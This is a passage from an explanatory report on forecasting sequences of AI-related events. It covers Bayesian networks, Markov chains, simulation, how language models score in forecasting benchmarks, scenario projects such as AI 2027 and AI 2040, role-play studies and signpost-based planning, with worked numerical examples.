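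These are forecasts of how people will change their minds, and nobody yet knows whether they will. All eight superforecasters were sceptics, who on average put the chance of extinction at 0.25 per cent. One person's strong opinion could put a question at the top, and every question had at least one respondent who thought it revealed little or nothing. The shortlisting was also unreliable. The researchers included one question chosen at random from the bottom half of the ranking, about AI making purchases by itself, and the experts later rated it the second most informative of those due by 2030.

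*CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) measured changes in belief from market prices instead. For each of 293 Polymarket questions, eight language models each proposed an earlier question that should be settled within a given 30 days. The researchers compared the average market price in the 24 hours before the proposed question's answer became known with the average in the 24 hours after. Since each proposed question gets only one answer, they couldn't calculate the value of any single question, but they could estimate the average value of each model's questions.

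The best model's questions were worth 0.016 bits on average, compared with 0.007 for a moment chosen at random and 0.129 for the best moment in hindsight. Only three of the eight models did significantly better than random timing. The prices may also have moved because of unrelated news.

Small differences in a question's wording mattered a great deal. One market was about whether anyone would return the jewels stolen from the Louvre. One model generated a question about whether police would identify or arrest a suspect, and the market moved by 0.135 bits when police made two arrests. Another model's question also required formal charges, which came four days later, when the market moved by only 0.002 bits. Similarly, in a tree about AI laws, a decisive committee vote might be a better branch than the signing ceremony.

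### When the condition never happens

The worked tree includes a forecast that a company will delay its release if there has been an incident and a law. This forecast can be scored only if both conditions hold, which has probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. A researcher who wants 250 scored forecasts of this kind would therefore have to collect about 1,250.

Markets have a practical version of this problem, because they must refund everyone's money on a conditional question if the condition fails. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* gives this as one reason markets have been slow to offer such questions.

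Scoring the whole tree avoids part of the difficulty, because someone who gives a probability to each of the eight paths gets a logarithmic score whatever happens. If the full path comes true, the score is −ln(0.12) = 2.12, which is also the sum of the scores for its three steps (0.92 for the incident, 0.69 for the law and 0.51 for the delay). But the score still doesn't test the forecasts in branches that events did not follow, so a forecaster could have put absurd numbers there without getting a worse score.

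A correct conditional forecast can also mislead anyone who reads it as a claim about cause and effect. Suppose companies delay 70 per cent of dangerous models and 10 per cent of safe ones, whether or not there is a law. Suppose also that legislators mostly act when models are dangerous, so five in six models are dangerous when there is a law and one in six when there isn't. Companies would then delay 60 per cent of models with a law and 20 per cent without one, as in the worked tree, even though the law had no effect. A hospital could still use these figures to judge whether to expect a delay, but a legislator deciding how to vote couldn't use them to judge whether a law would cause one.

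### Bayesian networks

The worked tree needed five probabilities instead of seven because it assumed that an incident affects the release only by making a law more likely. A *Bayesian network* makes such assumptions explicit. The forecaster draws an arrow from each event to the events that directly depend on it, then estimates each event's probability for every combination of outcomes of the events that point to it. With ten events and no more than two arrows into each, the network needs at most 35 probabilities instead of 1,023.

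We can then use the network to calculate the probability of any event given any others, including an earlier event given a later one. If we learn only that the company delayed its release, the probability that there was an incident rises from 0.40 to 0.16 / 0.30, or about 0.53. A common cause such as fast AI progress can be another event in the network, with arrows to each event it affects.

Networks also help people find out where they disagree. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* suggests keeping the structure of someone else's model and putting in one's own probabilities. If one critic of the worked tree thinks the probability of a law after an incident is 0.8 instead of 0.5, the overall probability of a delay rises from 0.30 to 0.35. If another critic accepts the 0.5 but thinks companies delay 40 per cent of releases without any law, instead of 20, it rises from 0.30 to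 0.45. The two should probably spend their time on delays that happen without a law, because that estimate changes the result more.

Leaving out an arrow can distort the forecast as much as a bad probability. If an incident makes a company cautious even without a law, the worked tree puts the chance of a delay after an incident too low. The arrows can't form a loop, although releases affect laws and laws affect releases. The forecaster therefore has to split releases and laws into dated events, such as a release in 2027, a law in 2028 and a release in 2029, which makes the network larger.

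*Improving Geopolitical Forecasts with Bayesian Networks* (Martin, January 2026) tested Bayesian networks on 694,442 forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, covering 303 questions about world politics, and the results were disappointing. The networks combined up to four facts about each forecast: the stated probability, its distance from the group's forecast, the number of days left and the person's past accuracy. The table shows the chance of ranking an event that happened above one that didn't, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

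| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Weighted and adjusted group forecast | 0.985 |
| Best Bayesian network | 0.940 |
| Best logistic regression (a simpler statistical model) | 0.839 |

Networks that learned links between the four facts did no better than networks that treated them as unrelated. Martin suggests that the group forecast already contained most of the useful information, and that the networks lost some of it by sorting exact numbers into a few categories.

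The networks linked facts about forecasts rather than releases or laws, and Martin left out conditional questions, so this was not a test of a chain of events. The result still suggests getting good group forecasts for each branch before building anything elaborate on them.

The winning method gave more weight to people who had been accurate and who updated often, and then moved the average p away from 50 per cent:

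adjusted forecast = p^1.5 / (p^1.5 + (1 − p)^1.5)

This adjustment turns 0.70 into 0.78. Applying it to every branch of a tree may be risky. Three steps at 0.70 give a path probability of 0.34, but three at 0.78 give 0.48, so an adjustment that works on single questions could make the forecast of a chain overconfident.

### Markov chains

A *Markov chain* suits situations that keep moving between the same few states. The forecaster lists the states and estimates the probability of moving from each one to every other in a fixed period. The next state depends only on the present one. The earlier model in which a company and a regulator matched each other's last move was a Markov chain with two states.

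Suppose AI policy is always in one of three states: normal, on alert after an incident, or restricted by emergency rules. The table gives invented probabilities for which state it will be in one quarter later.

| State now | Normal next | On alert next | Restricted next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| On alert | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Restricted | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |

If the starting state is normal, the probability of being normal after two quarters is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.86. Repeating the calculation gives 82 per cent normal, 12 per cent on alert and 6 per cent restricted after a year. In the long run, the probabilities settle at 70 per cent normal, 10 per cent on alert and 20 per cent restricted, whatever the starting state, so a forecast that far ahead is a base rate.

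The method's weak point is its assumption that history doesn't matter. Legislators on alert for the third time in a year may act very differently from those facing their first incident. The forecaster can add states such as "third alert", but each new state needs its own probabilities, and there are few past cases to estimate them from. The probabilities may also change as AI improves. In Perrier's example, a business that adopts AI might have fewer minor failures but a small new chance of going straight from normal operation to a major failure. Records from before the change would not show that chance.

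### Simulating many paths

When dates, delays and feedback matter, the calculations soon become too complicated to do by hand. *Monte Carlo simulation* instead uses a computer to play out the chain thousands of times, with each run producing one complete path.

In the worked tree, the computer draws a random number between 0 and 1 for each event, and the event happens if the number is below its probability. If the first draw is 0.31, the incident happens, because 0.31 is below 0.4. The law then has a probability of 0.5, so a draw of 0.72 means it doesn't pass. The delay now has a probability of 0.2, so a draw of 0.15 means it happens. In 10,000 runs, about 1,200 follow the full path and about 3,040 end in a delay.

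That only reproduces the answers from the table, but a simulation can also include timing. An attack in March might leave the legislature time to act before its summer break, while one in July would not. The output could then be the share of runs in which the law passes before the release, or the range that contains 80 per cent of the delays.

Events in one run should share causes. For example, the computer can draw a speed of AI progress first and use it for every later step. For delays, Perrier recommends a *copula*, a formula that lets the forecaster choose the likely length of each delay separately and then set how strongly the delays are linked. Two copulas with the same overall correlation can differ in how often very long delays occur together. Perrier also suggests giving each stage a small chance of an extreme failure, which an ordinary bell curve would make almost impossible.

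The AI Futures Project's AI Futures Model uses simulation to estimate when AI could take over AI research. Its inputs include growth in computing power and how much AI speeds up research. Many of these are uncertain, so each run uses a different combination of plausible values and produces dates for milestones such as the full automation of coding. The forecast is the spread of dates over many runs. Because AI progress speeds up further research in the model, a modest change in an early value can move the later dates a long way. The equations describe AI research, so anyone forecasting the worked chain would have to add rules for incidents and laws.

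Adding more runs doesn't correct bad inputs. With 10,000 runs, random error in the estimate for the full path is only about 0.003, whereas changing the three inputs by 0.1 moved the estimate by 0.09. Varying the inputs as well is a partial remedy. If the three probabilities are equally likely to be all 0.1 higher or all 0.1 lower, the full path has a probability of 0.21 or 0.06, for an average of 0.135. Every run still uses the same equations, so the spread of results doesn't account for the possibility that the equations are wrong.

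### Step by step or straight to the end?

*Recursive forecasting* predicts the next step, then uses that prediction to predict the step after it. *Direct forecasting* uses what we know today to predict what will happen at the later date, without predicting the steps in between.

Suppose a company's revenue grows by 10 per cent a quarter, but a forecaster estimates 12 per cent. The forecast for the next quarter is less than 2 per cent too high. If the forecaster feeds each prediction into the next, the forecast for three years ahead is 24 per cent too high, because the error compounds over 12 quarters.

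A direct forecaster would look at how much revenue grew over past three-year periods. This avoids repeating the mistake, but it needs a longer history. Five years of data contain 20 quarterly growth rates but only nine three-year periods, and the nine overlap so much that together they provide little more evidence than one.

Recursive forecasting tends to be more accurate when the history is short and the rule for each step is roughly right. Direct forecasting tends to be more accurate when enough past cases span the full forecast period and the rule repeats the same mistake at each step, such as ignoring the slowdown as a market fills up.

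Recursive forecasting of yes-or-no events can also go wrong if only the most likely outcome is fed into each step. In the worked tree, the most likely first outcome is no incident, and the most likely outcome after that is no law. The probability of a delay is then 0.2, but the correct probability across all branches is 0.30. A language model that writes a single scenario and then estimates the chance of its last event could make the same mistake. Carrying all the branches forward or simulating many paths avoids it.

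No published study seems to compare the two approaches on AI events. Step-by-step rules are uncertain because companies and governments change how they respond, and comparable past cases are rare, so a sensible forecaster would use both. If the tree gives a 30 per cent chance of a delay, but companies delayed only two of the last 20 comparable releases, one of the branches probably needs rechecking.

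### What language models achieve

All these methods need many probabilities, which are slow and expensive to get from people. According to Hindustan Times, a forecast from superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while the company FutureSearch charges a few dollars for an AI forecast that takes ten minutes. At that price, someone could buy forecasts for every branch of a large tree and update them daily.

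AI has become much better at answering single forecasting questions. Metaculus regularly compares its professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems, or bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bots' average score against the professionals, where zero is a tie.

| Period | Bots' score against professionals |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
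| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The professionals were still slightly ahead in both 2026 tournaments, but the gaps were small enough that chance could explain them. The bots' advantage over ordinary software comes partly from choosing the better bots, since a team of all 274 bots scored −12.1 in the summer. Averaging helps less when many of the forecasts are poor.

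An AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time on 5 September 2026, and other AIs came second and fifth. Hindustan Times reports that the winner's developer, Jeffrey Liang, spent less than 150 hours on it. The human entrants were not necessarily the best in the world. Rankings also depend on which forecasters are compared. In that year's spring Cup, one of Metaculus's own bots came 33rd out of 1,130. *AI forecasting in 2026* adds that it also came 33rd among the 54 forecasters who had answered more than three-quarters of the questions.

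The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench benchmark compares AI systems directly with superforecasters. In July 2026 the institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. De Neufville (2026) writes in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that "parity" meant the scores were statistically indistinguishable, so a small gap could remain.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the claim. The company, which sells superforecasters' predictions, says language models have not matched its superforecasters in its work for clients, though it admits the sample is small. It also argues that an AI that relies on market prices will follow the market even when it overreacts to news. De Neufville has the opposite commercial interest, since he works with the AI forecasting company Preseen. A year earlier, though, he had written that language models couldn't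 compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions.

Most of this evidence concerns single events over short periods. According to Metaculus, the spring 2026 tournament used 297 questions, all due by May. The Cup runs for four months. A forecaster at the AI company Mantic told Hindustan Times that he thinks people still have an edge when forecasting years ahead, but competent AI forecasters haven't existed long enough to test this properly.

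The limited evidence on conditional questions is less favourable. In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary questions, apparently because they did not fully understand what a condition was. Astral Codex Ten reported this in November 2026. The experts it consulted expected gradual improvement but thought AI was still worse than the top superforecasters at such questions. They were preparing a new test, and the late-2025 result may not describe current models.

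No competition described here scores a forecast of a whole chain. A user can at least check whether a model's answers are consistent by asking for the overall probability of a delay in one conversation and the branch probabilities in another. If the first answer is 0.45 and the branch probabilities imply 0.30, at least one of the answers is wrong.

The closest thing to a test on a sequence of events is *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026), which covers the war that began in the Middle East in February 2026. Li, Li and Zhou chose 11 moments between 27 February and 6 March and asked language models 42 questions about what would happen next, giving them only the news that was public at each moment. The models' reasoning was more reliable on economics and supplies than on politics with many actors, which suggests that forecasts of how governments and AI companies will respond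 to each other may also be less reliable. Their early answers predicted that the conflict would be contained quickly, while later ones described a long conflict. Because the models received fresh news at every stage, the study tested how they follow a sequence as it unfolds, not whether they could have forecast it from the start.

### When the model already knows the answer

Researchers would like to test language models on old questions, because the outcomes are available immediately. But a model's training data may include those outcomes, a problem called *leakage*. If the model answers a fifth of the questions perfectly from memory and has a Brier score of 0.20 on the rest, its overall score will be 0.16, which makes it look like a better forecaster than it is.

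Leakage can be especially serious for chains because one leaked event is evidence about the others. In the worked tree, learning only that the company delayed its release raised the probability of an incident from 0.40 to 0.53. A model with leaked information about the delay would therefore also appear to have predicted the incident.

Telling a model to pretend that it doesn't know what happened is unreliable, according to research that Li and colleagues cite, so they chose a war that began after the models' training data ended. Dai and colleagues used only periods after the models' stated cut-off dates, though for two models they had to use the release date instead. They turned off web search, because a website can update an old page without changing its date, and gave the models articles from a news archive with reliable dates. These precautions made it harder to include the newest models,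 which might have learned the outcomes during training.

The safest test uses questions whose answers nobody knows yet, as Metaculus does. But testing five-year forecasts this way takes five years, and the models that made them will be obsolete by then. Faster evidence about long chains of events will have to come from questions that have already been resolved, and newer models could have read about more of these.

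## What do scenario planning and war games add?

A conditional tree can only include events that someone has thought of. Scenario planners and war-gamers mostly work on finding events to include. Planners usually write several scenarios that can't all come true, and unlike forecasts, these don't need probabilities.

Kees van der Heijden, who once led scenario planning at the oil company Shell, explains in *Scenarios* (1996) when to use forecasting and when to use scenarios. Part of the future is predetermined, because its causes are already in place, and the rest is uncertain. In the short term, the predetermined part dominates and forecasting works well. Further ahead, uncertainty grows, but enough is still fixed to rule out many futures. He recommends scenarios for this period. In the very long term, almost nothing is predetermined, so planners can only hope.

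How far ahead AI forecasts are useful depends on the subject. A company's computing power next year depends largely on data centres it is already building, while a government's response to a break-in may be uncertain a week ahead. A planner looking eighteen months ahead might therefore use a forecast for computing power and scenarios for politics.

### From a decision to a set of stories

A standard scenario planning exercise starts with a *focal decision*, such as whether a hospital group should sign a five-year contract with one AI supplier. The planners list the *driving forces* that could affect the result, such as prices, laws and competition. They then pick out the *critical uncertainties*, which are the forces that are both important and hard to predict. Combining two of these, with two possible outcomes each, gives four contrasting stories.

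| | Free models stay close to the best | Free models fall far behind |
|---|---|---|
| **Law requires outside tests** | Tests delay the supplier's updates, and the hospitals can't switch to a cheaper model | Tests delay updates, but there is no good alternative anyway |
| **No such law** | The hospitals overpay for years | The contract works well |

The last step is to test strategies against the stories. The five-year contract works well in only one of the four, so the hospitals might ask for a right to leave after two years.

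Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025), in *Advanced AI*, used a more elaborate version of this exercise to write five scenarios, some with more than one ending. They work at the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, and wrote for policymakers in general, so they had no single focal decision. They began with 25 factors that could change major decisions, such as where to invest billions, and kept nine. They dropped public backlash because it matters mainly by making other events, such as an international agreement, more likely, and job losses because those depend largely on what AI can do.

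The team turned each of the nine factors into a yes-or-no question with a fairly precise definition. For example, a "multilateral AI safety agreement" requires at least 20 countries or regions, including the United States, the EU and China, to accept binding limits on AI development. The nine questions have 2⁹ = 512 possible combinations of answers. The team discarded combinations it considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, then grouped the rest into ten main stories. The four exclusions it describes leave 210 combinations, so unless it made many others, most of the reduction came from deciding which differences mattered.

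One of those exclusions removed worlds with powerful open models but no large-scale misuse. The team says it excluded them because misuse is more relevant to policy, not because they are unlikely. Readers therefore can't assume that a missing scenario is improbable.

The team put the events in order only when it wrote each story year by year. In the Diplomacy scenario, a major AI incident sharply slows the growth of the largest training runs. In one ending, progress then continues under careful control, and in the other, competition pushes companies to speed up again.

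Twenty outside experts commented on the drafts. The team had first assumed that an arms race would end in open conflict, but some of the experts thought a long standoff was also plausible, so the team wrote both endings. The experts included Kokotajlo and Lifland from AI 2027, and the team used that project's estimates of computing power as an upper limit. Any agreement between the two projects is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between independent groups.

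The Centre for Future Generations considered giving the scenarios probabilities but decided against it, because it wanted policymakers to think about each possibility and the decisions leading to it. Without probabilities, nobody can calculate a Brier score for the set. The Centre's method also ends once the scenarios are written, leaving policymakers to test their own strategies against them.

### One path, written period by period

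AI 2027 instead tried to predict what would happen. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the first period, up to mid-2025, then the next, and continued until they reached an ending. They then scrapped the draft and started again. About 25 tabletop exercises (games in which people play the main actors) and comments from more than 100 people also informed the story.

Writing a scenario one period at a time makes the author explain how each situation leads to the next, but it also makes early assumptions hard to change. Lifland told AXRP that the team could easily adjust the figures for computing power after writing the text. Moving the main events to 2028 or 2029, or making AI improve twice as fast, would have required a lot of rewriting, so they made few such changes, even after Kokotajlo's median forecast moved later.

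Lifland also explains that, for the most important points, such as when AI would automate research and how far governments would get involved, the authors tried to choose what they considered most likely. They also had to add many details they knew were individually improbable. Suppose a story's main development has a 50 per cent chance, and the writer adds three independent details that each have a 20 per cent chance if it happens. The full story then has a 0.4 per cent chance, but the main development still has a 50 per cent chance. A reader who rejects the story because of its details may therefore be rejecting a quite likely development.

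The published scenario has two endings, one in which companies keep racing and one in which they slow down. The authors thought the first was more likely. Lifland says they added the second partly to show what success might require, and partly because a single ending might have made them look more certain than they were.

### AI 2040 is a plan

AI Futures Project published its next scenario, *AI 2040*, in July 2026. Unlike the previous one, it describes what its authors think should happen, and calls this "a recommendation, not a prediction". In the story, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, from 2030 to 2040.

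Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains the rules the authors followed. The United States makes only good decisions, but every other actor has to behave believably, including by trying to thwart the United States when that is in its interest. The blog's author, Scott Alexander, wrote some of Plan A, so the post is not an outside review.

The main event is a deal between two governments that don't trust each other. They take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, find the existing ones and move them to data centres that both sides can inspect. This would account for an estimated 98.5 per cent of existing chips. According to the plan's calculations, a government would need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage with the hidden 1.5 per cent. This is one reason the plan is meant to be completed within a decade or two.

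Rodriguez and Cox (2026), a summary of an interview with Kokotajlo, puts the chance of this plan or something like it happening at 5 to 20 per cent. Kokotajlo sees a roughly 15 per cent chance of total catastrophe even if the plan happened. These figures imply a 4 to 17 per cent chance that the plan goes ahead and avoids total catastrophe.

AI 2040 is close to a conditional forecast of how China, companies and voters would respond if an American president tried to follow its plan, so it would make little sense to grade it by whether the deal happens. If no president tries, nobody will be able to score most of it.

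### Do scenarios make people less overconfident?

In *Multiple Scenario Development* (1993), business strategy researcher Paul Schoemaker ran experiments on how working with scenarios changed the ranges that business students gave for uncertain quantities. The ranges generally became wider, but scenarios that seemed too extreme did not reliably widen them.

Widening a forecast's ranges improves it only if they were too narrow. Wider ranges would probably have helped the AI Digest's participants forecast AI companies' revenue, but on the benchmark questions, where the ranges were about right on average, widening them would only have made the forecasts less informative. Schoemaker's result shows that scenarios can reduce confidence, but not that they improve predictions.

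### Role-play against game theory

There is more direct evidence that acting out a conflict can improve a forecast. In 1999 New Zealand's government split up its state electricity generator. To predict how the new companies would behave, a private competitor, Contact Energy, had its executives play the new companies' managers. The results were so different from what the executives expected that the executives ignored them. *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (Green, 2002) reports that a Contact manager later said the role-play had correctly shown what would happen.

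Green then compared role-play with other methods on real conflicts that had already ended, usually with names and other details disguised. Each participant in a role-play received one role and a description of the conflict. In a pay dispute between nurses and their managers, for example, two people played managers, two played union negotiators and one played a mediator. They met for up to about an hour, then chose from a list the decision that matched their outcome. Other students read the same material and predicted the decision without role-playing. Game theorists, who study how people make decisions that depend on each other, received the same material by email.

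In the first study, game theorists were right 37 per cent of the time, students using their own judgment 28 per cent and role-play groups 64 per cent. Green later dropped one of the six conflicts, which was about a drug company, because nobody had played the consumers on the other side. Without it, the game theorists' advantage over the students almost disappeared.

*Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green, 2005) added three conflicts to the remaining five. The table gives the percentage of correct forecasts.

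| Conflict | Random guess | Students' judgment | Game theorists | Role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artists' protest over state support | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
| American football players' pay | 25 | 13 | 29 | 60 |
| Selling appliances through supermarkets | 33 | 15 | 23 | 75 |
| Telephone company takeover | 25 | 29 | 0 | 40 |
| Steel company's investment | 33 | 35 | 22 | 59 |
| One employee's pay grievance | 25 | 35 | 43 | 60 |
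| Iraq and Syria's dispute over river water | 33 | 51 | 75 | 90 |
| Nurses' pay dispute | 33 | 64 | 50 | 82 |
| **Average** | **28** | **31** | **31** | **62** |

Role-play did best in all eight conflicts. Taking the most common forecast for each conflict improved the results, with role-play correct in seven cases and game theorists in three. These results surprised many people. Before giving talks on the subject, Green and his colleague J. Scott Armstrong asked 77 audience members how accurate they expected the forecasts to be. The median answers were 50 per cent for game theorists and 40 per cent for role-play.

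Green's *Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts* compared 106 expert forecasts with 169 from novices, again for eight conflicts. The experts did little better than the novices, and neither group did much better than guessing. One possible reason for role-play's advantage is that players have to respond to what the others do, instead of imagining every move themselves.

Two groups of commentators suggested that some conflicts might suit game theory better than those in the first study. Green responded by choosing three new conflicts of types that game theorists had written about. On these, the game theorists' accuracy rose to 39 per cent, from 26 per cent on the earlier five, but role-play reached 63 per cent.

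The comparison was less fair to game theory in another way, because Green found no evidence that the game theorists had built formal models. He therefore tested their judgment more than the theory. They were also unpaid volunteers, and only 21 of the 558 he first contacted sent forecasts. But *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment* (Armstrong, 2002) argues that the biases in the first study's design favoured game theory, for instance because the game theorists could skip conflicts they found hard to predict. Armstrong was not neutral, though, since Green had taken four of the first six conflicts, and much of the data, from Armstrong's earlier work.

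A more serious problem for AI forecasting is that Green knew the outcomes when he prepared most of the material. For six of the eight conflicts, the list of possible decisions was written after the conflict had ended. Someone forecasting the response to a future AI incident would have to write the list in advance, and could leave out what later happens. Even with hindsight, the lists were imperfect. For three of the conflicts, most of the five people who compared the options with the real outcome thought that no option fully matched it.

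Each role-play also predicted a single decision rather than a sequence. If a method is right 62 per cent of the time on each of three decisions, and its errors are independent, it will get all three right only 24 per cent of the time.

### What AI war games can show

In the game *Intelligence Rising*, teams play governments and AI companies as the technology advances. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reports what facilitators noticed in 43 games over four years. Races between teams made the situation less stable. Players often reached international agreements, but in many cases it was doubtful whether these would last. Cybersecurity mattered a great deal, and unexpected crises could completely change the course of a game.

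These reports help forecasters build a tree. If players often agree to a treaty and then doubt that the other side is obeying it, a forecaster whose tree has only a branch for signing should add one for cheating. But we can't infer the real-world probability of cheating from the number of games in which it occurs.

The organisers decide a lot of what happens in a war game. If they start every game with a cyberattack to see how players respond, the frequency of attacks in the games doesn't show how likely attacks are in reality. The players also know they won't face the consequences a real leader would. A student playing a president, for example, doesn't have to win an election afterwards. Green could count how often groups reached the same decision because at least ten groups acted out each conflict from the same material, but in AI war games the players and events often change from one session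 to the next.

The number of games is also small. If six of ten groups choose to pause AI development, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate among similar groups runs from about 26 to 88 per cent. A reaction with a one-in-ten chance per game has about a 7 per cent chance of never appearing in 25 games. Games can therefore show us reactions that people in that position might choose, but we can't rule out a reaction because it never appeared.

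### Vivid stories and missing steps

The usual objection to scenarios is that a vivid story seems more probable than it is, as the conjunction fallacy would suggest. The reception of AI 2027 gives this some support. Lifland says people focused on the timing more than the authors expected, and some fixed on the year 2027. He thinks the title was partly to blame. A story has to give its events dates, or at least an order, and readers may remember a date after they have forgotten how uncertain the authors were about it.

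Supporters reply that writing a story exposes steps that a summary would skip. For example, the AI 2027 team tried to write a slowdown ending in which making AI safe took much longer than two or three months, but they couldn't find believable political events that would give researchers enough time. In the published ending a few months are enough, and Lifland accepts that this takes some luck. Someone who had written only "governments slow AI down until it is safe" might have missed this difficulty.

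AI 2040 then tries to supply those political events, and its detail helps readers find further gaps. One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement pointed out that the American government never takes over the AI companies in the scenario, despite having strong political reasons to. The reader also doubted that a deal with China could work while the companies remain private. A forecaster could turn this criticism into a new branch with its own probability.

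Both sides can be right, because finding a missing step in a story is a different task from judging how likely the story is. Noticing what the slowdown ending lacked did not make it more probable. If anything, the difficulty of writing that ending was a reason to lower its probability. Scenarios are therefore most useful for deciding which questions to ask, and forecasters should estimate the probabilities separately.

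### Attaching questions to scenarios

In *A Better Crystal Ball* (2020), J. Peter Scoblic and Philip Tetlock proposed combining scenario planning with forecasting. Planners first write several scenarios for the distant future. They then look for earlier events that would be more likely on the way to one scenario than to another, and turn these into precise questions for forecasters. As the answers arrive, the planners learn which scenario is becoming more plausible. The answer to a single question is rarely much evidence about a whole scenario, so Scoblic and Tetlock recommend clusters of questions.

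The Centre for Future Generations' scenarios could be used in this way. Suppose we consider only Diplomacy and Arms Race, and ask whether the American and Chinese governments will both start AI projects worth more than $10 billion by a given date. We might judge that this has a 60 per cent chance if the world is heading for Arms Race and a 20 per cent chance if it is heading for Diplomacy. If w is the probability of Arms Race, the overall probability of the projects is

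0.6w + 0.2(1 − w)

If forecasters put the chance that both governments start such projects at 30 per cent, then w, the probability of Arms Race, must be 25 per cent. If both governments then start the projects, that probability rises to 0.25 × 0.6 / 0.3, or 50 per cent.

The calculation wrongly assumes that one of the two scenarios must happen. A third possibility, such as AI progress stalling, would need its own share of the probability. The 60 and 20 per cent figures are also judgments, and forecasters can't check them by answering the short-term question. Forecasters could be excellent at predicting government spending and still tell us little about whether it leads to an arms race.

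The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, tried a similar approach on its public forecasting site, Foretell. *Future Indices* (Page, Aiken and Murdick, 2020) describes the method, using relations between the American defence department and technology companies as an example. CSET broke this subject into measurable quantities and asked the site's users to forecast them. It then checked whether the forecasts departed from past trends, and combined the results into an overall picture of where relations were heading.

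The trial showed that a research centre can turn a broad scenario into questions that a crowd can answer. It did not test whether the combined result predicts which scenario will happen. Testing that would require many sets of scenarios, each with forecasts made in advance, and enough time to see which scenarios happen.

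## How should planners act on forecasts of long sequences?

Planners who follow Scoblic and Tetlock's method can learn which scenario is becoming more likely. They still have to decide what to do, but some choices are the same in every scenario. For example, a hospital group should keep copies of its patient records where attackers can't reach them. The copies are useful after a criminal attack, a failed software update or a fire, so the group doesn't need to forecast any of these events before making them.

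Other choices work out well only under some sequences of events. The five-year contract with one AI supplier worked well in only one of the four stories in the earlier example, so a forecast may be worth paying for when making that decision. It helps planners to identify the decision first, because a forecast that couldn't change it has no practical use.

Convergence Analysis, a research organisation that studies AI strategy, draws a similar distinction. It says some approaches, such as strong international regulation, help in many scenarios, while some others work only if making AI safe is technically easy. It also warns against considering uncertainties one at a time. For example, someone might prefer human-level AI to arrive in 20 years instead of five, but change their mind if safety turns out to be easy.

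### Lead time

The *lead time* of a measure is how long it takes to become effective after the decision to adopt it. Planners need an 18-month forecast to decide on a measure with an 18-month lead time, but for a measure with a one-month lead time they can wait for a one-month forecast, which will usually be more accurate.

Suppose the hospital group wants to be ready for an attack by 1 July 2028.

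| Measure | Lead time | Latest decision |
|---|---|---|
| Practise working on paper | 1 month | 1 June 2028 |
| Sign up a second AI supplier | 6 months | 1 January 2028 |
| Replace old network equipment | 18 months | 1 January 2027 |

The group has to decide about the equipment first, when it knows least. In the invented chain of four events, the forecaster writes in January 2027 and expects the hospital attack that July. To have new equipment ready in time, the group would have had to order it by January 2026, a year before the forecast.

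The median forecast is usually the wrong date to prepare for, because there is a 50 per cent chance that an attack comes earlier. If planners will accept a 10 per cent chance of being too late, they should find the date by which forecasters give the attack a 10 per cent chance of happening, then subtract the lead time to get the date to start preparing.

Shortening the lead time can help as much as forecasting further ahead. If surveys, designs and choosing a contractor take up 12 of the 18 months, the group can do that cheap work now and wait until January 2028 to decide whether to buy the equipment.

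### Prepare now or wait for a warning?

A *signpost* is an observable event, chosen in advance, that shows which path events are following and triggers a review or an action. Whether planners should wait for one depends on how often it gives them enough warning to act.

Suppose an AI incident has a 0.3 chance of happening this year. It would cost the hospital group £10 million if the group is unprepared and £2 million if it is prepared. Preparing costs £1.5 million. On average, doing nothing costs 0.3 × £10 million = £3 million, and preparing now costs £1.5 million + 0.3 × £2 million = £2.1 million.

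The group could also wait for a signpost, such as a similar attack on a hospital abroad, and prepare only if it appears. Suppose the signpost appears early enough to prepare for 70 per cent of incidents, but also appears in 20 per cent of the years without one.

| What happens | Probability | Cost | Probability × cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signpost in time, then incident | 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 | 1.5 + 2 = 3.5 | 0.735 |
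| Incident without a timely signpost | 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 | 10 | 0.900 |
| False alarm | 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 | 1.5 | 0.210 |
| No signpost and no incident | 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **1.00** | | **1.845** |

Waiting costs about 1.85, so it beats preparing now by 0.25. The group shouldn't spend more than that on watching for the signpost.

If the signpost appears early enough to prepare for a share s of incidents, the average cost of waiting is 3.21 − 1.95s. This is less than the 2.1 cost of preparing now only if s is more than about 57 per cent. If a signpost appears before 90 per cent of incidents but leaves enough time to prepare for only 50 per cent, waiting costs at least 2.24 on average, so the group should prepare now.

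Waiting works in the original example because the signpost changes the best decision. If it appears, the probability of an incident rises to 0.21 / 0.35, or 60 per cent. If the year passes without it, the probability is only 0.09 / 0.65, or 14 per cent. Preparing costs 1.5 and reduces the cost of an incident by 8, so it is worthwhile if the probability is above 1.5 / 8, or 19 per cent. An indicator that moved the probability only between 25 and 35 per cent would be useless here, since the group would prepare in either case.

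The original forecast only has to be precise enough to show which option is cheapest. With this signpost, doing nothing is cheapest if the chance of the incident is below about 6 per cent, waiting is cheapest between 6 and 38 per cent, and preparing at once is cheapest above that. Two forecasters who say 15 and 35 per cent disagree a lot, but the group should wait whichever it believes.

### Testing strategies against many futures

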